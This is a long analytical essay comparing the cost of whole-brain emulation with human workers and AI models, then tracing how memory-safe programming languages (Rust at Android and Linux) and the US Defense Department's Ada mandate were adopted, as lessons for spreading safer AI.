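Synapses account for 98 per cent of the computation, and most of it is unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so at nearly every update a synapse has received no spike. An *event-driven* program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. The memo assumes that this cuts the computation for the whole simulation by a factor of about 25, that learning doubles it, and that storing numbers less precisely doubles each chip's speed. It concludes that about 5,000 H100s could do the arithmetic. This seems to count the saving from lower precision twice. Counting it once, on the same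 assumptions, gives about 9,000.

The mistake does not affect the final cost, because memory determines how many chips are needed. The chips have to store the state of every synapse, including the silent ones. At 32 bytes per synapse, that takes about 5.4 petabytes. Storing the states at lower precision reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes, which would fill more than 40,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The memo reaches its central figure of 20,000 H100s by also deleting many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that deleting them is harmless in a detailed brain simulation.

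At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 H100s cost $40,000 an hour. By the memo's estimate, these chips could run the emulation at one to five times human speed, so an hour of the emulated person's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. They couldn't reach ten times human speed, because each chip would have 10 microseconds per update and updating the neurons alone would take 11.

### Checking the estimate

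The memo's starting figures match those in the online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which gives about 10^19 operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory for a human brain. But the memo takes its figures per neuron and per synapse from the same project's data, so the match is not independent confirmation. Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, but he assumes the simplest possible neurons, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

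The weakest input is the number of synapses. The online summary leaves it to be determined, and the memo assumes 170 trillion. Schons says a simulation with 48 trillion synapses has a fifth to a tenth as many as a human brain. If he is right, the brain has between 240 and 480 trillion, and the emulation would need 28,000 to 56,000 H100s instead of 20,000.

The assumed speed is also far beyond what anyone has achieved. In the simulation that Schons mentions, researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain, mainly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another. At $2 per chip per hour, one hour of simulated life would have cost between $1.8 million and $3.3 million, although chips that old would rent for less. Even the slowest speed in the memo's range would therefore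 require running more complicated neurons much faster than the record simulation ran simple ones.

More detail could raise the cost further. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that full realism might require hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five. If each neuron had a hundred compartments and the computation grew in proportion, the neurons alone would need about 46,000 H100s to run at human speed.

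These figures also leave out the cost of the scan. Suppose 1 per cent of the forecast world total, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, ran 20 emulations non-stop for five years at human speed. The emulations would produce about 876,000 hours of work. A $4 billion scan would add about $4,600 to the cost of each hour, and a $100 billion scan would add about $114,000.

### People and AI models are cheaper

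The memo compares an emulation with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. The emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much, and its only added ability would be to work up to five times as fast.

Emulations look even more expensive when compared with AI models. If one copy of a frontier model runs on eight to 16 H100s, the chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. Each copy would cost $16 to $32 an hour and write far faster than a person. If future models need 100 chips per copy, the same hardware could still run 200 copies. If a person takes three hours to write a 2,000-word briefing, the same work would cost at least $24,000 with an emulation and about nine cents with a model priced at $30 per million tokens.

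### What could close the gap

Simpler neurons would reduce the arithmetic but do little to reduce the memory needed. At the bottom of Zanichelli and colleagues' range, 0.3 million operations a second per neuron, about 200 H100s could do the arithmetic for all the neurons at human speed. But a budget of $200 an hour rents only 100 H100s. At 20 bytes per synapse, these could store about one synapse in 400, whereas the memo's most aggressive pruning suggestion keeps one in ten.

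Chips with more memory would help somewhat. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 5,600 of them would have as much memory as 20,000 H100s. Using them would save money only if each rented for less than 3.6 times the price of an H100.

Engineers have also built *neuromorphic* computers, which are event-driven and have circuits that work like networks of spiking neurons. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take about 1,330 to hold 170 trillion synapses. To match the professional's cost at human speed, each machine would have to rent for 15 cents an hour. If the machines could run the brain 20 times faster, that would rise to $3. Neuromorphic hardware also suits simple neurons better than the memo's detailed ones, whose electrical state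 changes continuously.

Better chips would eventually close the gap with human wages. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, leading supercomputers gained about 42,400 times as much processing power between 2004 and 2024 but only 540 times as much memory. If memory became cheaper as fast as its capacity grew, costs would fall 40-fold in about 12 years and 200-fold in about 17. If costs depended on processing power instead, the same reductions would take seven to ten years.

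Cheaper chips would not close the cost gap between brain emulations and AI, because owners of AI models can buy them too. Only savings specific to emulation would help.

*Distillation* might provide such a saving. Engineers would train a smaller neural network to reproduce the emulation's behaviour, much as AI developers train small models to imitate large ones. If the network needed only Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, it could run on about 15 H100s for $30 an hour. It would then cost less than the professional and about as much as a copy of a frontier model.

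But the training data would be expensive. A year of the emulated person's life, run at five times human speed, would cost about $70 million. Someone who says 15,000 words a day would produce about 5.5 million words a year, far fewer than language models are usually trained on. Engineers could learn more from the spikes inside the emulated brain, especially if it divides neatly into regions that they can copy separately. The spike data might capture how the person responds over the next few seconds. To capture how their beliefs develop over months, engineers might have to run the emulation for many simulated months, which raises the question of whether the emulated person would experience them.

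Distillation also weakens the reason for choosing an emulation, because a network trained only to match someone's behaviour is closer to a language model trained on their diary than to an emulation of their brain.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a very different result in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. In the economy he describes, companies scan a few hundred of the most productive people and make huge numbers of copies. The copies compete for work, so their wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the hardware. The economy doubles in size every month or so.

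Hanson assumes that emulations arrive before AI that can do most jobs cheaply. An emulation would then only have to cost less than a living worker. By the memo's figures, its cost would have to fall 40- to 200-fold, which better chips might achieve in a decade or two. After that, employers would adopt emulations without persuasion, because any that refused would lose to competitors that used them.

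Hanson's assumption that emulations would arrive before other human-level AI now looks wrong. Frontier models can already be copied in the way that drives his economy, since a developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. An emulation would compete with models that cost $16 to $32 an hour and keep improving, while a faithful copy of a person stays about as capable as the original. Hanson's reasoning about copying still holds, but it favours mainstream AI unless governments halt AI development long enough for emulations to catch up.

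### How soon an emulation could be ready

Emulation has made progress in small animals. In September 2026, the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*). According to 新智元's Chinese news report *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), the map took ten years, and correcting the tracing of its 166,700 neurons took 44 person-years. Two days after publication, a graduate student had used GPT-6 Astra to make the map steer a fly in the video game Minecraft.

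AI thus made the programming very quick, but other steps take much longer. At the fly project's rate, correcting a map of 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million person-years. Schons reports that a Google tool called PATHFINDER cuts this labour about 80-fold, to roughly 280,000 person-years. Human neurons are also much larger and more branched than a fly's, which would probably add to the work. Schons and many experts expect AI to automate the correction almost completely, but slicing, swelling and photographing the tissue would still take time.

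The fly demonstrations are also less impressive than they look. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The programmer who made one, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, conceded that the model was overtrained on a single track and used little of what the fly sees. The map of the fly's brain gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, so programmers have to guess or fit these values.

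In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that it produced several behaviours. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls it a work in progress. Two weeks later, researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also control a fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that this shows a danger of using deep learning to fill in such models. A simulated fly may walk convincingly because of the training rather than because of its modelled brain.

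The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years, and a human emulation in a few decades. Schons's forecast, from the same project, puts a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and says human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

More capable AI could shorten the wait but probably not eliminate it. The memo estimates that even if superintelligent AI took over the project tomorrow, it would need about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown in dishes take one to three months to mature, chemically preparing a brain takes several weeks, and a careful team would test the whole process on a mouse before destroying a human brain. In Kokotajlo's fast scenario, the emulation would arrive too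 late even with the superintelligent AI's help.

Some critics add that emulation research could help AI developers first, because a partial understanding of how the brain learns would be useful to them long before anyone could emulate a whole person. The memo's author thinks the effect would be tiny, estimating that $100 million of emulation research would bring powerful AI forward by about a day. But that estimate extrapolates from neuroscience's small contribution to recent AI, and would be far too low if the brain's learning rules turned out to be what AI was missing.

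### Is an emulation trustworthy because it is human?

Since AI would do most work better and cheaper, a buyer who paid more for an emulation would be paying for its humanity. That has some value, because people have long experience of how other people behave and go wrong, and the volunteer whose brain was copied could have a record of decades of honest conduct. A faithful copy would have that person's values, whereas a language model has learned from human writing and ratings.

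But even small errors in the copy could matter a lot. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, sedatives impair memory, and lack of sleep disrupts learning, all through slight changes in the brain's chemistry. If an emulation's rules for learning were wrong by a similar amount, it might begin as the volunteer and gradually become someone else. The only way to find out would be to watch it for months and compare its behaviour with what the volunteer would have done, which is the kind of testing a moonshot was supposed to make unnecessary.

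The first emulations may not copy any particular person. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human without any real person's record of good conduct. Researchers may also use machine learning to fill in what they cannot measure. Each part they fill in this way makes the emulation more like an ordinary AI model, which gives buyers less reason to pay extra for it.

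Even a perfect copy would be in a situation no human has faced. It might run at five times normal speed, alongside copies of itself, with an editable memory and perhaps great power over others. A person's honesty in ordinary life is limited evidence of how their copy would behave in that situation. A competitive market also might not choose the most honest volunteers, because employers in the economy Hanson describes select people for their productivity.

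A buyer who wants human judgement can usually hire a person. A hundred copies of a trusted expert, running at five times human speed, would do 500 hours of work in one hour and cost $4 million. Five hundred living experts would charge $100,000 for the same amount of work. They would also disagree with one another and catch some of each other's mistakes, while the copies would tend to share the same blind spots.

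## Adoption by choice: the move to memory-safe programming languages

Software companies have long been free to choose between a faster technology and one that is safer by design. The programming languages C and C++ let programmers control a computer's memory directly, and programmers often make mistakes with it. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome to such mistakes. *Memory-safe* languages prevent most of these mistakes. Apart from the American military, which for a time required Ada, hardly anyone required programmers to use one. Programmers still adopted safe languages for most applications decades ago, but operating system developers have only recently begun to do so.

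### How a memory error works

This fragment of C decides whether to open a door:

```
char typed[8];
int admitted = 0;

strcpy(typed, input);
if (strcmp(typed, "opensez") == 0) admitted = 1;
if (admitted) open_door();
```

The third line of code copies the visitor's input into `typed` without checking that it fits. `typed` has room for eight characters, just enough for the seven-letter password and the invisible character that marks its end. If the computer stores `admitted` directly after `typed` and a visitor enters nine letters, the ninth overwrites `admitted`. `admitted` is then no longer 0, so the door opens even though the password was wrong.

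This is a *buffer overflow*. Programs can also read too far. In the Heartbleed bug of 2014, OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, did not check the message length an attacker supplied, and so revealed private data from its memory. Another common mistake is *use-after-free*, in which a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it after something else has been stored there.

### Safety at a running cost

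Languages such as Java and Go prevent overflows by checking every access against the size of the object. They prevent use-after-free by having a *garbage collector* release memory instead of the programmer. It regularly works out which objects the program can still reach and releases the rest.

Garbage collection takes time. *Distilling the Real Cost of Production Garbage Collectors* (Cai, Blackburn and colleagues, 2021) tested five collectors for Java and found that they made programs with a modest amount of memory take at least 7 to 82 per cent longer. Most applications can tolerate this. A program that spends most of its time waiting for a user or a database loses little, and its owner can add memory so that the collector runs less often. Programmers also work faster when they don't have to keep track of memory, so many companies chose garbage-collected languages for productivity and got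 memory safety as well.

An operating-system kernel is a harder case, because a slow kernel slows down every program on the machine. *The benefits and costs of writing a POSIX kernel* (Cutler, Kaashoek and Morris, 2018) measures the penalty using Biscuit, a kernel written in Go. Biscuit's code was 5 to 15 per cent slower than nearly identical code in C, and the longest single pause for garbage collection on a busy web server was 115 microseconds. Cutler, Kaashoek and Morris (2019) report that 40 of the 65 Linux flaws that let attackers run their own code in 2017 were memory-management errors, and that Go would have stopped the attack in all 40.

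The developers of Biscuit, a kernel written in Go, considered a 15 per cent slowdown reasonable where speed isn't critical. They noted that two popular versions of Linux come with security and debugging features that reduced performance by up to 25 per cent in one test, and that most people probably leave these on. But Linux stayed in C, partly because of the slowdown and partly because moving it to Go would have meant starting again. Biscuit took four years to write and still had only 58 system calls, the requests that programs can make of a kernel.

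### How Rust removed most of the penalty

Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, does without a garbage collector. Every object has one owner, and the program releases the object's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the object, but the compiler checks that no borrower outlasts it. For example, the compiler rejects this program:

```
let list = vec![10, 20, 30];
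let first = &list[0];
drop(list);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first number in the list, the third frees the list's memory, and the fourth tries to print the number that was stored there. A C compiler would generally accept the equivalent program, which might then print anything. Rust's ownership check adds nothing to the running time because it happens before the program runs.

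Rust still checks most array accesses at run time. Davis, Pai and Palit (2026), in *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance*, compared 12 programs written in both C and Rust. In eight cases, at least one Rust version was faster than the C version or less than 10 per cent slower. Some were much slower. A simple sorting program took 2.95 times as long in Rust because it repeated a check inside a loop. When the team changed the compiler so that the check ran once, before the loop, the Rust program ran as fast as the C version.

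Much of the remaining burden falls on programmers, who have to arrange their code so that the compiler can verify that it is safe. Like the gatekeepers described earlier, the compiler rejects some programs that are actually safe. Programmers can get around this by marking a block of code `unsafe`, which permits a few operations that the compiler can't check, such as direct access to hardware. They then have to check for themselves that those operations are safe.

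### What happened at Android

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities that year. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share had fallen below 20 per cent by 2025. The number of these vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

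Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. Android's programmers also had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review. If these figures are right, Rust's safety penalty at Android is negative, because the safer language also made the programmers' work easier.

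All of this evidence comes from Google, which promotes Rust, and no outsider has run a controlled comparison. Vander Stoep compares changes of similar size by programmers from overlapping groups, but changing an old C++ component may be harder than adding to a new Rust one. Google also improved the protections around its older code in the same years, which probably accounts for some of the fall in vulnerabilities.

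The figure of 0.2 rests on a single error in about five million lines, an overflow in an image decoder that the team fixed before release. One error is very little evidence, but the upper limit of a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million lines. People have also had less time to find flaws in newer code. If programmers wrote the Rust code evenly over four years, and flaws take 2.5 years on average to find, about half would still be hidden. Allowing for both problems, the rate of memory vulnerabilities per line in the Rust code would be at least 400 times lower than the historical rate for C and C++.

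About 4 per cent of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks. If those lines were as faulty as Android's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, far more than the one the team has found. Vander Stoep suggests the rate is lower because programmers review such blocks more carefully and Rust still applies most of its checks inside them.

### Why Google left the old code alone

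Rewriting old software is expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Android avoided most of this cost by writing new code in memory-safe languages and changing old code only to repair it.

This works because programmers find and fix flaws as code ages. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) models the process as exponential decay. If a flaw lasts λ years on average, the share of the original flaws still present after t years is

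e^(−t/λ)

If λ is 2.5 years, five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A wider study of open-source software implies a slower decay, with 3.4 times fewer flaws per line after five years. In Google's simulation, the number of memory vulnerabilities falls sharply even though the amount of memory-unsafe code keeps growing for a while.

The method also saves money, because a company has to write new code anyway and pays extra only for the difference between the two languages. Suppose a line costs $1,000 to write in C++ and 10 per cent more in Rust. Spending the extra $100 on a new line prevents 7.4 times as many flaws as spending $1,000 to rewrite a five-year-old one, or 74 times as many per dollar.

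Memory-safe code can even be faster if it makes other protections unnecessary. Chrome used to run its QR code generator in a sandbox, an isolated process that limits the damage an attacker can do. Google replaced the generator with a Rust version, removed the sandbox, and found that the new generator ran 20 times faster.

### Costs that remain

A company that switches to a memory-safe language has to train its programmers, and the benefits may take time to appear. Android's review times improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to growing experience with Rust. American government guidance also lists new tools, reorganised code and dependence on outside libraries among the drawbacks, according to SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities*.

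Old and new code also have to work together. The Rust compiler can't check what a C function does with the memory it receives, so programmers write a layer of partly unsafe Rust between the two languages. Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to make it easier to combine Rust with C++. *Asterinas* (2025), which presents a new operating system in Rust, argues that adding safe layers to an old kernel inevitably takes a lot of unsafe code.

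Regulators and customers expect evidence that the programming tools used for cars, aircraft and other safety-critical products are reliable. Several suppliers now offer a version of Rust qualified for cars, but *MISRust* (2026) reports that industrial use is still limited and that replacing small components looks like the most feasible way to adopt it.

### What governments did

Governments mostly gave advice, and only after Android had started switching. In 2024, the White House called on the technology industry to adopt memory-safe languages widely. That year, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, found that more than half of critical open-source projects used memory-unsafe languages, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In June 2025, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published joint guidance on memory-safe languages. The NSA (2025) urged organisations to consider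 whether switching was practical for them and said they did not need to rewrite all their existing code.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers of digital products to design them securely in proportion to the risk and to deal with vulnerabilities. Under the text passed in 2024, most of these duties apply from December 2027. But the Act doesn't prescribe a programming language, so a manufacturer can keep using C if it can meet the requirements in other ways. In a 2026 talk, Wallach still described the official American advice as gradual rewriting, and said there isn't enough money to do this for old software.

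Government advice may have helped engineers persuade their managers, but Android's early start and the productivity figures suggest that companies had their own reasons to switch.

### Linux after five years

Linux shows how slow voluntary adoption can be even when the penalty is small. The Rust for Linux project began in 2020, and the kernel accepted Rust in 2022 as an experiment to test whether its benefits outweighed the technical and social drawbacks. In December 2025, the project's leader, Miguel Ojeda (2025), submitted a change declaring the experiment over after senior developers had agreed to keep Rust.

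Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'* reported that the kernel had 34 million lines of C and 25,000 of Rust in April 2025. *XRust* (Xu, Ze and colleagues, 2026) counted 50,703 lines of Rust by September 2026, still only about 0.15 per cent of the kernel. If Rust kept doubling every 17 months, it would take another 13 years to match the amount of C the kernel had in 2025.

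Rust is spreading faster in new code. Drivers, the programs that operate particular devices, contained 95 lines of Rust in early 2024 and 19,726 by September 2026. OSnews' *The future for Tyr* reports that Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem, said the subsystem was "about a year away" from refusing new drivers in C. Anyone contributing a new graphics driver would then have to use Rust, which had previously been a choice.

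Rust's guarantee doesn't cover everything that can go wrong in a kernel. In 2025, developers found a severe flaw in Binder, a Rust driver that Android programs use to communicate. One operation moved items to a temporary list while another assumed they were still on the original, and together they could corrupt the list. Xu and colleagues tested ten Rust drivers for similar timing errors and found two that nobody had known about.

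### Can AI translate the old code?

If AI could translate C into safe Rust cheaply, companies would no longer have to wait for old code to disappear. DARPA, the American military research agency, has funded six teams to attempt this since June 2025 in a programme called TRACTOR, which Wallach manages. An older tool, c2rust, translates automatically, but its Rust is full of `unsafe` blocks and has the same errors as the original. Wallach gave Google's Gemini a short C program with a password overflow much like the one above, and Gemini produced a safe, readable version.

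Larger programs can be translated too. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes translations that took 1.16 to 2.62 times as long to run as the originals, without any attempt to make them faster.

Wallach thinks the harder task is persuading a team to abandon code that works. Old software often has few tests and no specification apart from the code itself, and users may depend on its odd behaviour. The AI-written proofs described earlier could show that a translation preserves that behaviour. Proving seL4 again with AI would cost an estimated $100 to $200 a line. At that rate, proving a translation of all of Linux correct would cost $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion. That is a lot for a project that gives its software away, but far less than the $34 billion that a rewrite would cost at $1,000 a line.

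### Would safe AI spread the same way?

Kernel developers for years rejected safety measures that reduced performance by 5 to 15 per cent, despite strong evidence that memory errors were dangerous. They began to accept a memory-safe language when it ran about as fast as C and could be added a piece at a time. An alignment moonshot that relied on voluntary adoption would probably need a similarly small performance penalty, or a benefit to customers other than a lower risk of catastrophe. Unreliable AI agents are expensive to supervise, so a guarantee that reduced the need for supervision could be such a benefit. Android gained a comparable benefit from memory safety because fewer code changes had to be withdrawn.

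But Rust had an advantage that guaranteed-safe AI lacks. Staying within an object's memory means the same thing in a game as in a bank's database, so Rust's designers could specify it once for every program. Customers of guaranteed-safe AI would often need a new world model and safety specification for each use.

Programmers can also replace one C function with Rust and leave the rest of the program alone, but nobody can replace a twentieth of a neural network with verified parts. Replacing the whole network is easier, because a business can often switch to another supplier's model with little new code. A safe AI that took ordinary requests and performed as well as its rivals could therefore spread much faster than Rust has. An emulated person would take ordinary requests but cost thousands of dollars an hour, while adopting a gatekeeper that needs a formal specification would be closer to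 rewriting a program.

The larger difference is in who benefits from partial adoption. Every component that Google writes in Rust makes Android safer, whatever other companies do. With AI, one unsafe system could harm everyone, including the customers of safe ones. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 40 per cent. A developer that switches to a perfectly safe design bears the whole burden of switching, but it and everyone else still face a 37 per cent risk. If five switch, the risk is still 23 per cent.

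Google could also see its choice working because it counts vulnerabilities every year, and it can repair the ones it missed. A developer that prevented a catastrophe would have no similar count to show its customers, and it might not get a chance to repair a mistake.

Android's method would transfer best to the ordinary harms of AI in particular jobs. A factory could require a gatekeeper for every new machine that an AI controls and leave its existing machines as they are. Each gatekeeper would prevent accidents from the day it was installed, and the factory would keep the benefit. But another factory could still run the same AI model without a gatekeeper.

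## Adoption by government purchasing: the US Ada mandate

Instead of waiting for companies to choose a safer technology, a government can refuse to buy anything else. The US Defense Department tried this with Ada, a programming language designed to catch mistakes early, which it required for most new software from 1987 until 29 April 1997. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review the department commissioned, Ada by then made up about a third of the department's weapons code but only about 2 per cent of all computer applications in the United States.

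### Why the department created Ada

In the early 1970s, the army, navy and air force each had their own programming languages, and some contractors invented one for a single project. A widely cited estimate puts the Defense Department's total at 450 or more languages and dialects, but nobody had counted them thoroughly. *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says over 300. Each language needed its own tools and trained programmers, and often only the company that had written a system could maintain it. Between 1968 and 1973, the cost of the department's computer systems rose by 51 per cent, even though hardware was getting much cheaper.

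The department found no existing language that met its needs for the computers inside weapons, so in 1977 it paid four companies to produce competing designs. The winning design, by a team under Jean Ichbiah at Cii-Honeywell Bull, became Ada.

Ada lets programmers declare that two numbers are different kinds of thing:

```
type Feet is new Float;
type Metres is new Float;

Altitude  : Feet   := 2000.0;
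Hilltop   : Metres := 700.0;
Clearance : Feet   := Altitude - Hilltop;
```

An Ada compiler rejects the last line because it subtracts metres from feet. A C program that stored both as ordinary numbers would report a clearance of 1,300 feet, but a 700-metre hill is about 2,300 feet high, so the aircraft is below its top. Ada also checks array accesses while the program runs, which stops buffer overflows like the one in the password program.

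The Department of Defense first required Ada in 1983, for new mission-critical software. Contractors were slow to adopt it, so a 1987 directive extended the rule to nearly all the software the department maintained. Using another language required a waiver and evidence that the alternative would cost less over the system's life. Congress still thought too many projects were using other languages, and wrote the requirement into law from June 1991, as GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991) explains.

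### The evidence that Ada was better

The most careful comparison comes from Verdix, a company that sold programming tools and wrote about half of its own code in C and half in Ada. *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada* (Zeigler, 1995) analysed the company's records of changes to that code. All but two of the 62 programmers had worked in both languages, and they used the same tools for each. C cost about $10.50 a line to develop and Ada $6.60. Customers found 0.68 defects per thousand lines of C and 0.10 per thousand lines of Ada.

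A line of Ada might do less than a line of C, so the National Research Council compared the cost of adding a feature. It calculated that a feature took about 16 per cent more lines in Ada, which reduces Ada's advantage to 1.37-fold on cost and 5.9-fold on defects. Zeigler's count of features puts the cost advantage higher, at 1.63-fold.

Both cost figures are uncertain. The records seem to count a change to each file as a separate feature, but Ada programmers usually describe a component in one file and put its working code in another, so one Ada feature may count twice. The last row of the table counts only changes to files of working code. This probably errs in C's favour, because some of Ada's description files, which the row leaves out, also contain working code.

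| How the comparison counts output | Ada's advantage on cost | Ada's advantage on defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1.6-fold | 7-fold |
| Features, as Zeigler counts them | 1.6-fold | 7-fold |
| Features, with the council's adjustment | 1.37-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Changes to files of working code | 1.02-fold | 4.6-fold |

The Ada code had fewer defects than the C code by every method of counting, but its cost advantage nearly disappeared under the last one. Other reasons for caution are that Zeigler worked for Rational, which had merged with Verdix and sold Ada tools, and that the C code was older and included the largest components. Ada's advantage in bugs fixed per feature also fell from about twofold to 1.6-fold in the most expensive parts of the product.

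Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. NASA's Ada projects had less than half as many defects as its Fortran projects between 1988 and 1994. Ada also seemed cheaper at first because programmers reused more code, but Fortran projects made similar savings once they copied the method. A later NASA analysis found Ada 40 per cent cheaper. Boeing used Ada for 60 per cent of the systems on its 777 airliner and found no correlation between a system's language and its number of problems. The council gives no figures for this finding, so it is unclear whether Boeing allowed for differences in the systems' size and difficulty.

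The council warned that most of the data were proprietary, that companies counted lines and defects differently, and that only successful projects may have reported their results. It concluded that Ada produced fewer defects, but that the evidence for lower costs was inconclusive. Its caution about costs is more credible because its committee included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products, one of them Rational.

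The department itself had collected little evidence. In 1989, GAO found that the department had not demonstrated any savings and did not have a full list of its Ada projects. By then the department had spent about $201 million on three organisations that promoted Ada or better software methods, and the military services had spent another $190 million on projects to support Ada.

### Why buying power was not enough

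Ada mostly benefited the Defense Department, which had to maintain the software for decades, while its contractors had to pay upfront for new tools and training. The department usually chose contractors one system at a time and focused on the cost of development, so a contractor that bid more in order to use Ada could lose the work to a cheaper rival, even if Ada would have saved the department money later.

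The mandate caused serious problems at first because it came before the tools were ready. Good Ada compilers took several years to appear after 1980, and the early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. Many companies tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and committed themselves to other languages. By 1997, Ada compilers were as good as those for comparable languages, and one was free, but these companies were unwilling to reconsider Ada.

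Meanwhile, the commercial software market grew so quickly that the department went from being a dominant customer to a large one, and toolmakers focused on the bigger market. A new microprocessor usually got a C compiler first, and an Ada compiler was often among the last to arrive. Sellers of databases and operating systems supplied interfaces for C programs, but the Ada versions often came months or years later and cost more. These delays became more of a problem because the department wanted to save money by using more commercial products.

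Programmers had little reason to learn Ada. Fewer than 5 per cent of American professional programmers used it, and only six of the 53 leading computer science departments taught it. Ada made up under 3 per cent of the references to languages and tools in a sample of newspaper job advertisements, while C and C++ each made up over 23 per cent. The department had contributed to this isolation by publicising Ada as a military language, and for a time Ada technology was subject to export controls.

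These problems reinforced one another, because companies with few Ada programmers bought few Ada tools, which gave suppliers less reason to improve them. Even a technically better language could not easily overcome this. The National Research Council cites Xerox, which compared four languages for the software inside its machines and judged Ada the best on features, implementation and cost. Xerox still kept writing most of this software in C and C++.

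The requirement also covered too many kinds of software. Ada suited weapons, which need custom software that responds within strict time limits. For payroll, logistics and office work, the department could often buy a finished commercial product or use specialised tools that built simple applications quickly. Some projects gave up good tools for designing screens and menus only because they did not produce Ada code.

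### Waivers that hardly anyone requested

A good waiver system could have corrected this by exempting projects for which Ada was a poor choice. But only very senior officials could grant a waiver, and many managers feared that asking for one would make them look bad. Some used Ada where it wasn't worth the cost, and many others ignored the rule. The National Research Council learned that the services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, although they approved most requests. Yet in 1994, C, which had never been an approved language, accounted for 22 per cent of the department's mission-critical code in languages of Ada's generation.

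The council thought officials had enough expertise to judge the few waiver requests they received, but doubted they could have handled the number that would have arrived if everyone had obeyed the rules. The rules could also defeat their own purpose. In Harbaugh's online discussion *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)* (1997), the programmer Robert Eachus described projects whose computers had an Ada compiler that had not passed the official tests. The projects were forbidden to use that compiler, but because it existed, a waiver for another language was almost impossible to get. Robert Dewar, whose company sold an Ada compiler, recalled a team that wanted to use Ada, but the general in charge insisted on C++.

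The department then withdrew its funding for Ada. It had budgeted $10 million for support in 1994 and planned to spend almost nothing by 1998, because it assumed that commercial suppliers would take over. The council disagreed, because the tool suppliers still depended on the department. Under the plan, contractors would have been legally required to use a language that the department no longer paid to maintain.

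### A narrower mandate, or none

The National Research Council advised the department to require Ada only for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and to spend about $15 million a year supporting it. If the department would not spend the money, it should drop the requirement. Even in a weapon, the rule would apply only to parts that were critical or longer than 10,000 lines, and only if no better commercial product existed. Managers closer to each project would consider exceptions as part of a wider review of the project's software plans.

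The council justified the spending with a deliberately cautious estimate. The department had 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons. If programmers changed 8 per cent of them each year at $40 a line, maintenance would cost $160 million. The council assumed that better tools and more experienced programmers would each cut the cost by 8 per cent:

$160 million × 0.92 × 0.92 = $135 million

The annual saving of $25 million would exceed the $15 million investment. The two reductions of 8 per cent are judgements rather than measurements, but the investment would pay for itself even if the combined saving were only about 9.4 per cent.

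Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible for the policy, said in emails posted by Harbaugh that he accepted every recommendation except the narrower mandate. He also supported spending the $15 million. He expected engineers to accept Ada more readily if the department preferred it but did not require it, and a department spokeswoman confirmed this reasoning to the trade journalist John Keller.

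*Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997) ended the mandate and the need for waivers. It required projects to choose a language by weighing life-cycle cost, risk and the ability to work with other systems. *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo* (Linda Brown, 1997) confirmed that the order had taken effect as soon as Paige signed it.

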